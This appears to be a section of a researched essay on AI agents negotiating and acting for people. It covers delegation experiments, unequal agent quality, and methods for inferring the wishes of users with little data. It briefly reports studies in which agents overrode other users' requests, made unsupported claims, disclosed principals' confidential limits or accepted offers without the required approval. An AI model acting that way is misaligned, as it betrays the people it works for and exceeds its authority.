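People can also use AI in a negotiation without handing over the decision. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of AI assistance in a game where 243 participants, in groups of three, traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. An advisor recommended each move, a coach commented on a move the player had planned, and a delegate made the move for the player. All three ran on the same model, and players decided on each turn whether to use them.

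| Help available | Share of the possible group gains | Participants who would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 21% |
| Advisor | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% |

The figure for no help comes from an earlier study that used the same game. Groups did best when they could use delegates, but the difference from no help was no longer statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

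People who liked the advisor often said they wanted to stay in control. Their changes probably cost them money, because the game had assigned each chip's value and the agent didn't have to guess what they wanted. But if an agent were choosing the traveller's flight to Lisbon, checking its choice would let her correct any misjudgment of how much she minds a night in an airport. Delegation is therefore most attractive for people whose agents have a lot of data about them, or for tasks where everyone wants the same thing.

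Players who made their own offers in games with delegates gained more than players in games without AI, and slightly more than those who used the delegate. Zhu and colleagues think this is because delegates proposed bigger trades that were good for both sides. The evidence is tentative because the differences weren't significant after the correction and players chose whether to delegate. But it suggests that a person without a good agent can sometimes benefit from dealing with someone who has one.

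In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order, on behalf of simulated users. Groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted.

### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) defines its title term as the differences in power and outcomes that arise when people differ in whether they have agents, how many they have, and how good those agents are. The paper argues that this inequality differs from earlier digital divides in two ways. First, a person with many agents can have them pursue many tasks at once, much like an employer with a large staff. Second, agents compete directly with each other, so someone with a weak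 agent may have to bargain against a stronger one, whereas a slow laptop doesn't make its owner worse at haggling.

The framework divides an agent's quality into intelligence, speed, reliability, ability to use tools, and disposition, such as how aggressively it bargains. In the framework, the user's own skill also affects how much she gets out of the agent. The agent's knowledge of the user isn't on the list of qualities, but the book-trading experiment suggests it belongs there.

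Including how much information an agent has about its user in the framework would change who appears to be at a disadvantage. A wealthy person who switched to an expensive new agent yesterday would score well on all the current qualities, although the agent might have almost no information about her. Having more agents wouldn't solve this, since ten agents that lack the same fact about a person are likely to make the same mistake.

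#### Whether agents could narrow older gaps

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that agents could give everyone the kind of help that wealthy people already get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants, such as challenging unfair charges or negotiating terms. They expect this to shift power from companies to individuals. Sharp and colleagues also think this is possible, particularly if capable agents become cheap or public services provide agents that fill in forms and claim benefits for people.

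Unequal fidelity is more worrying when users bargain with each other than when each deals with a company. Suppose two patients dispute their hospital bills. One has an agent with years of her records, while the other's agent has only the bill and a good knowledge of billing rules. Both may pay less than they would have without an agent, even if the first patient saves more. But if they bid against each other for the same flat, any advantage one agent gives its user hurts the other user.

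Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few other resources are likely to depend more on their agents, and so have more to lose from a poor one. Pattison and colleagues explain that websites currently have almost unlimited discretion to block agents, even those acting on a user's instructions. They argue for a strong presumption that people may delegate to an agent any access they already have.

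Another proposal is to change the rules of the market. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers auctions as a fair way for agents to divide resources. Giving everyone the same budget would prevent rich users from outbidding poor ones, but an agent still has to know what its user values to spend the budget well. In Project Deal, for example, everyone had $100, and one person still ended up with two snowboards.

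### An experiment that would vary only the data

A user who has given her agent a lot of personal data may also have a better model and more practice at writing instructions, so comparing her with a newcomer would mix up three possible causes. Project Deal isolated the effect of the model, and the car negotiations came close to isolating the effect of skill at writing instructions. A similar experiment could isolate the effect of personal data.

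Researchers could recruit several hundred people willing to share long personal records, such as their messages and purchases. Each person would first privately state how much every item on offer was worth to them, under a payment scheme that rewards honest answers. The researchers would then run several copies of the market at once, only one of which would be real, as in Project Deal.

Every agent would use the same model and standard instructions. In each market, a person's agent would be randomly assigned no personal information, a five-minute chat or her full record. Each person's agent would therefore have more data in some markets than in others, and so would the agents of the people she traded with. Comparing her results across markets would show what the additional data was worth to her.

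The researchers should measure her surplus, based on the values she stated at the start. Prices alone could be misleading, because an agent that buys her a second snowboard at a low price has still wasted her money. The researchers could also check whether people with unusual values gain most from a long record, as the statistical theory predicts.

To make the results more useful, the researchers could let some data-poor agents ask their principals a few questions during the negotiation and test whether this closes the gap. They could also repeat the experiment with a stronger model, which might make up for missing data or get even more out of a long record.

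The experiment would have to be large. Project Deal's 782 deals across all four markets were barely enough to detect a seller's advantage of $2.68. Detecting an effect half that size with the same confidence would take about four times as many deals.

### When an agent knows too much

More data could also make a person's results worse, because an agent can reveal what it knows. The bicycle seller's agent needs to know her limit of $40 to choose the best price. But if it mentions the limit to a buyer who would have paid $100, the buyer can offer $40 and refuse to go higher.

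In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured the harm from such leaks with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test based on an agent's legal duties. The agent negotiates against a program with fixed rules. If the agent reveals its principal's limit, the program offers that amount and won't improve on it. If the agent reveals a weakness, such as a deadline or eagerness to buy, the program concedes at most half of what it otherwise might have.

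A simple agent that followed careful rules and never revealed the limit captured 70% of the available surplus on average. When Liu's only change was to add a sentence stating the limit, the agent captured none. The 17 language models he tested revealed the limit in 2% to 80% of negotiations, depending on the model. 48% of their agreements broke at least one duty to the principal, for example by disclosing something confidential or accepting an offer without the required approval.

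These results probably exaggerate the danger for users of the best current agents. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, and they did little or no reasoning before answering. He also deliberately made the program harsher than today's AI negotiators, which often fail to exploit a limit they have learned.

In Project Deal, for example, one participant asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. The agent advertised for a bicycle, saying it had "up to $100 burnin' a hole in my pocket" and that a bike would change everything. The seller's agent could have held out for more, but it asked for $75 and settled for $65.

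An agent should have only the personal data its task requires, because it might leak the rest. A medical record could help it dispute a hospital bill but not sell a bicycle. Liu gave each agent both the principal's limit and a better price that it could accept without asking. A seller could instead tell her agent only the better price. The agent would then have to ask before accepting less, and it could never reveal her real limit. But she would have to answer more questions, and she would lose a sale if she didn't reply in time.

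## Ways to infer the wishes of people with little data without guessing too far

Engineers call it a *cold start* when a system has to serve someone it has little or no data about. An agent in this position can draw on other people's data, track how unsure it is, ask questions, or avoid steps that would be hard to undo. These methods can fail in different ways, so an agent will usually need several at once.

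### Borrowing from other people's data

Preferences differ from person to person, but people mostly have preferences about the same things. Nearly every traveller cares somewhat about price, travel time and departure time. A system can therefore learn from many users what there is to care about, and then find out how much each of these things matters to a new one. In the simplest version, a person's score for an option is

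score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K.

Each f is a feature of the option, such as the length of a layover, and is the same for everyone. Each w is the weight a particular person gives to a feature. Discovering the features takes a lot of data, but that data can come from anyone. Much less is needed to set a person's weights, though it has to come from that person.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) is a version whose features people can read. Every user answers the same questionnaire by picking the best of several replies to each question. A language model reads the questionnaire, without anyone's answers, and proposes 20 features on which the replies differ, such as humour. A smaller model rates each reply on each feature from 1 to 5. The system then finds the feature weights that make the user's picks most likely, assuming that a reply whose weighted score is one point higher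 is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked.

Given 50 answers from a user, FaST was 75% accurate at predicting which of four explanations the user would prefer, and it was about as accurate with 16 answers. But the test used eight simulated users, who differed only in how expert, detailed and friendly they wanted an explanation to be. Real people's preferences are unlikely to fit 20 features as well.

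Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, applied the same idea inside a language model. A common way to personalize a model is to train a private adapter for each user, which in their tests meant 4.19 million numbers per person. They found that the adapters overlap a great deal. Their system, LINEUP, keeps 32 adjustments that all users share. It uses a new user's history to shortlist some of them, then uses her current request to choose and weight four. It then adds a small correction that depends on eight numbers fitted to her records.

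One test was to sort news articles into categories as a particular user would. The last column of the table gives macro-F1, a score that weights rare and common categories equally.

| Method | Records from the user | Accuracy | Score with categories counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | None | 0.783 | 0.536 |
| Private adapter | One | 0.793 | 0.536 |
| LINEUP | One | 0.806 | 0.560 |
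| Private adapter | Full history | 0.801 | 0.556 |
| LINEUP | Full history | 0.822 | 0.621 |

LINEUP was slightly more accurate with one record than the private adapter was with a full history. One record gave LINEUP 59% of the accuracy gain it got from a full history, but only 28% of the gain in the last column. Other people's data seem to make up for a short record mainly in common cases, while rare cases seem to require more of the person's own history. The test may also overstate how well the method works, because the researchers cut longer histories down to one record instead of using people whose records really are short.

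Most of LINEUP's benefit came from finding the right shared patterns. On a film-tagging task, it scored 0.634 without the eight personal numbers and 0.645 with them. When the researchers shortlisted adjustments at random, the score fell to 0.497.

Results are weaker when a system has to work out someone's general preferences from unrelated behaviour. *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) rates people as positive, negative or neutral on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness and communication style. Its system, AlignXpert, predicts which of two replies a user would prefer, a task where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. AlignXpert was right 54% of the time with two past interactions, while ordinary language models reached only 51% with 16. However, even AlignXpert's best version reached only 59% with 16 interactions.

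Real people's preferences would probably be even harder to infer, because their comments are less consistent than those in this study. Li and colleagues had no usernames, so they built each "user" from Reddit comments with similar characteristics and kept only sets whose comments were consistent on at least one dimension. They conclude that inferring preferences is the main difficulty, since accuracy rose from 71% to 91% when they gave the system the correct ones. However, they derived those correct preferences by comparing the same two replies the system had to choose between, which comes close to giving it the answer.

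### People whom the shared patterns do not fit

Pooling can fail an atypical user in two ways. The system may start with weights common among other users and adjust them to her too slowly. This is a known drawback of shrinkage, and a longer record corrects it. The shared features may also leave out something she cares about. If hardly anyone in the training data refuses to fly on Saturdays, a traveller who keeps the Sabbath will seem to have erratic tastes in price and travel time. No set of weights on those features can describe her, even after a hundred bookings, so she needs to be able to tell the agent directly that she won't fly on Saturdays.

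*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how poorly pooled models can predict the preferences of people with rare tastes. In one of its datasets, 85% of users have one of two common types of preference, and the rest have one of three rare types. The models had to pick which of two replies a user would prefer.

| Training method | Users with rare preferences | Users with common preferences |
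|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Adding a learned code for each user | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Adding extra weight on users with rare preferences | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The first model did much worse than chance for people with rare preferences, because it gave them what the majority wanted. Two other methods designed to personalize did little better, at 31% and 34%.

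One remedy is to give these users more weight in training, but this made the model slightly worse for everyone else. PAFO avoids this by training a specialist model for each group, then training a single model to reproduce each specialist's predictions for its own group, including how strongly the group prefers one reply over another. The final model doesn't need data on which group someone belongs to.

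Most of the improvement came from the codes for individual users, and PAFO added about five points. A newcomer has no such code yet, so these results are better evidence about people with rare tastes than about people with little data. The method also needs enough people with the same rare taste to form a group, so it does little for someone whose preferences are almost unique.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Meta Reward Modeling, a method aimed at new users. It gives every user the same starting weights, then adjusts them in a single step using that user's few recorded choices. Training looks for the starting weights from which this step works best, with extra emphasis on users whose choices the system still predicts poorly. The researchers tested the method on 1,287 people, with about six conversations each, from PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations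 with chatbots. It predicted correctly 65.3% of the time, compared with 64.4% for a model that treated everyone the same. Most of the other personalized methods they tried did no better than the unpersonalized model.

For the lowest-scoring tenth of new users, predictions were correct only 37.9% of the time, and the extra emphasis on hard users accounted for just 0.7 points of that. Many of these people may have scored low by chance rather than because they have unusual tastes. If a model were 65% accurate for every user and each had ten test comparisons, the lowest-scoring tenth would be at about 37% by chance alone.

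The same confusion limits reweighting. A user whose answers the model predicts badly may have rare preferences or may just have answered inconsistently, and the model learns nothing from extra weight on inconsistent answers. Cai and colleagues found that concentrating on the hardest tenth of users in each batch worked worse than concentrating on the hardest half, even for the users whose answers were predicted worst.

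FaST gives a more hopeful result for one of its simulated users, Grog, a half-orc barbarian in a fantasy game who likes to charge at his problems. None of the actions on the questionnaire suited him well, and even the ones he chose averaged only 2.9 out of 5 for fit. FaST still learned from these choices that he leans toward aggression, and the actions it then wrote for him averaged 3.3. The system can represent Grog by changing a weight because he is extreme on a feature it already has, whereas the traveller who keeps the Sabbath needs a feature that may not exist.

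### Keeping track of uncertainty

If an agent stores only its best guess about someone, a guess based on one remark looks the same as a guess based on fifty bookings. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps a distribution for each user instead. The system turns each of the user's past choices into an estimate with a variance, and gives more weight to estimates with smaller variances.

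Suppose one booking suggests that a traveller would pay $30 to avoid an hour's wait, with a typical error of $20. A clear remark suggests $50, with a typical error of $10. The variances are 400 and 100, so the remark gets four times as much weight as the booking. The combined estimate is $46, with a typical error of about $9.

The system then compares this distribution with preference patterns learned from all users, and spreads the person's weight over the ones that fit. If those patterns give different predictions about which reply she would prefer, the system lowers its confidence by dividing the difference d between the two replies' scores by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of the patterns' predictions. With d = 2 and v = 0, the predicted chance that she prefers the higher-scoring reply is 88%. With v = 8, it falls to 73%.

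On PRISM, variational reward factorization's advantage over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when the system had just one example of a new user's choices. The method also reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy to 2.7 percentage points, from 8.4 for an unpersonalized model. But in one version of a test on rating summaries, the gap rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2 points.

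A weakness of the rule for combining estimates is that each new choice makes the result more certain, even if the choices conflict. For example, a traveller might take the cheapest flights on holiday and the fastest ones for work. An agent that combined all her bookings this way could become very sure that she wants a compromise between price and speed, which she never does.

Estimating variance also helps when a model learns from only one person's data. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, trained a separate model for each user to judge which of several drafts that user would have written. On product reviews, a quarter of the models gave almost every draft the same score, so they couldn't be used to choose between drafts. Letting the models estimate a variance reduced such failures, because confusing examples then had less influence on training. But the study included only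 the 20 or 30 people with the longest records for each task. If a quarter of the models failed even for them, a separate model is unlikely to work for someone with five records.

#### Describing the person in words

Some systems ask a language model to write a short description of the user from a few clues, and then act on it. Users can read and correct such a description, which they can't do with eight unexplained numbers. But language models are very good at making up plausible people, so the description may be convincing even where it doesn't match the user.

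Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, gave models pairs of replies and had them describe someone who would prefer one or the other. In one pair, the question was whether brownies would be fine for a school cake drive. The first reply was a simple yes, and the second added that they may need individual packaging. A model described a user who would prefer the first as valuing simplicity, and one who would prefer the second as practical. When a second model read such descriptions, it picked the intended reply up to 91% of the time. The descriptions were nearly as convincing for replies that most people had rejected.

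Descriptions of people who would like an unpopular reply reveal needs that are uncommon but reasonable. Balepur and colleagues found that training a model on these descriptions made it better at serving people who state such needs. In one case, a model trained the usual way suggested that a user who had said they were sober hire a bartender.

The result is a reason for caution, though, when an agent is trying to understand a new user. Someone who picked the short answer about brownies may value simplicity, may have been in a hurry, or may already have bought the packaging. A model can write a convincing description of the user for each possibility, so sounding right is hardly evidence that a description is true.

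*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) found a related bias when models inferred people's personalities from their web browsing. The models turned ambiguous behaviour into stereotypes, much as digital twins built from demographic facts can, and their predictions were "worse than knowing nothing". Having the model consider several hypotheses about each person reduced the average error from 0.945 to 0.762, but the correlation between predicted and actual traits was still only 0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with 46 people. The error may have fallen mostly because the guesses became less extreme.

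A description can also contain almost nothing about the person. For *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) had a small model describe famous people from examples of their preferences. On a measure of shared words, its descriptions scored 0.23 for the right person and 0.22 for a random one. GPT-4 did a little better, with 0.29 and 0.26, and newer models probably infer more. Even so, training on written descriptions helped a model serve new people more evenly, which suggests that readable profiles are useful if the agent checks what goes into them.

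One way to check whether an agent is guessing too far is to label each of its claims about a person by source. In the tests for *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), a model gets three facts about a user, writes a personalized reply, and then sorts its own claims into four kinds: facts the user stated, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. These are good categories for an agent's notes. But the paper argues that models' self-monitoring is misleading, so the user should be able to see and dispute the labels.

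### When a question is worth asking

An agent that knows it is unsure what someone wants can ask them. In 2023, Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues introduced GATE, a method in which a language model interviews someone about a task before attempting it. The interviews often drew out more information than instructions people wrote themselves, and people found them less work. GATE let the model choose its questions, while *BED-LLM*, in 2025, estimated how much each possible question would reduce the model's uncertainty. By 2026, researchers were also training agents to recognize when to ask, as in *CLEAT*.

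Reducing uncertainty about a person's wishes is useful only if it could change what the agent does. For example, if a traveller can choose her seat later, there is no point in asking now whether she prefers the window, even if the agent cannot predict her answer.

Suppose her agent finds a cheap ticket with an overnight layover. If the layover is acceptable to her, buying the ticket leaves her $120 better off than not buying it. If it isn't, she ends up $400 worse off. Answering a question costs her $5 worth of time and attention. If the agent is 70% sure that she would accept the layover, buying without asking is worth

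0.7 × $120 − 0.3 × $400 = −$36

on average. If it asks, it buys only when she says yes, which is worth 0.7 × $120 − $5 = $79.

| Agent's confidence that the layover is acceptable | Buy without asking | Don't buy | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −$36.00 | $0 | $79.00 |
| 99% | $114.80 | $0 | $113.80 |

If the agent is 99% sure that she would accept, asking costs slightly more than it saves. In general, asking is better than buying without asking when the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of the question. Here the agent should ask if it thinks the chance that she would accept is between about 4% and 98.75%. Above that range it should buy the ticket without asking, and below it, it should not buy the ticket.

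This lets us calculate what a lack of data costs. Suppose 70% of travellers would accept the layover, and a data-rich traveller's agent already knows whether she is one of them. Data-rich travellers gain $84 on average. A newcomer's agent that can't ask does best by not buying, so she gains nothing. If it can ask, she gains $79. One question reduces the gap from $84 to $5, and the newcomer gets the ticket she would have chosen. People with little data can therefore be represented just as faithfully, but they have to answer more questions.

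Some answers are also useful more than once. If the traveller's answer applies to two trips instead of one, then at 99% confidence it prevents $8 of expected losses and is worth the $5. A new user's agent should therefore first ask about preferences that will matter again, such as how she feels about long waits, rather than about details of one booking.

#### What the calculation takes for granted

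The traveller may not know the answer, or may give one that she later regrets. If her answers are wrong 10% of the time, whatever her true preference, asking when the agent is 70% confident is worth $58.60 instead of $79, which is still much better than guessing. But errors can accumulate over several answers, which may be one reason no model in *Beyond expert users* did as well through conversation as it did with a full list of preferences.

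The agent's confidence also has to match its accuracy. An agent that claims to be 99% sure in cases where it is right 70% of the time would buy without asking and lose $36 on average, when it could have gained $79 by asking. Its overconfidence would cost its principal $115 per decision, 23 times the cost of asking. Over-extrapolation is so harmful for people with little data because it produces wrong guesses and also removes the agent's reason to check them.

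An agent with well-calibrated confidence can still fail people whose wishes are unusual. Suppose 99% of travellers would accept the layover, and an agent has no data on a new user. The agent is right to be 99% confident that the user would accept it, and a developer who wants the best average outcome will have it buy without asking. This saves users $1 each on average, but the one in a hundred who would have refused the layover loses $400, and the agent doesn't ask her because people like her are rare.

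An agent that books travel could ask every new user once whether a typical booking would get anything wrong for them. Someone who can't climb stairs or won't fly on Saturdays can answer in a sentence, and the answer applies to every later trip. People won't think of everything, but the facts that most often make a typical booking unusable are probably among the easiest to remember.

### Limiting what the agent does alone

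The agent in the flight example needs to be 98.75% sure to act without asking because a mistake costs $400, but it can often reduce that cost. If the airline allows cancellation for $20, the agent can buy the ticket, tell the traveller about the layover and let her cancel. It then needs to be only 75% sure. The same reasoning favours drafting an email over sending it, and reserving a table over paying a deposit.

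This works only if she reads the message. If she misses half of these messages, a mistake costs $210 on average, and the agent again needs to be almost 98% sure. An agent should therefore not treat a step as reversible just because the airline allows a refund.

Asking the person to confirm before a purchase is safer, but how well it works depends on what the agent shows them. "Buy this ticket for $410?" is easy to approve, while "This one has a fourteen-hour wait overnight. Is that all right?" raises the detail the agent is least sure about. If an agent asks for approval of everything in the same way, people will probably stop reading the requests.

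A person can also give the agent narrow authority and widen it later. The traveller might let it rebook a cancelled flight for up to $50 more, but not accept an overnight stop. Fell proposes a version of this, in which agents handle only the kinds of decision on which they have already agreed with the person.

Finally, an agent can show its assumptions and let people edit them. An entry might read: "You would pay about $20 to avoid an hour's wait. This is typical of travellers, and you haven't told me otherwise." The second sentence matters most, because users can see from it that the number came from other people. Thonet and colleagues argue that users should see which features affect a system's behaviour and be able to opt out of some of them. This is feasible with 20 named features but much harder with LINEUP's eight numbers, so a developer may have to give up some accuracy to get a profile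 that people can correct.

#### Does caution give new users a weaker agent?

One objection is that these methods give users with little data a worse product. For example, a long-time user's agent might buy a cheap fare at three in the morning, while a newcomer's agent would ask first, and the fare may be gone by the time the newcomer wakes up and answers.

Waiting for an answer has a cost, but it is usually smaller than the cost of guessing. Even with a one-in-five chance that the fare disappears before the newcomer replies, asking her is worth about $62 when her agent is 70% confident. If her agent acted without asking as readily as the long-time user's does, it would get worse results because it has worse information, and she would lose $36 on average.

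The objection is much stronger against blanket rules. If a company made every new customer approve every action for a month, most would lose convenience for no benefit, because the agent's starting assumptions are right about most everyday things. How cautious an agent should be depends on the decision, and the age of the account is a poor guide. A new user's agent can buy milk on the first day, since the worst outcome is the wrong carton, but a long-time user's agent may still need to ask before it books an overnight layover or buys a second snowboard.

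People who choose to withhold data should be able to answer a question for one errand without the agent storing the answer. They should also be able to tell the agent which subjects to stop asking about. On those subjects, the agent can offer two or three options and let the person choose.
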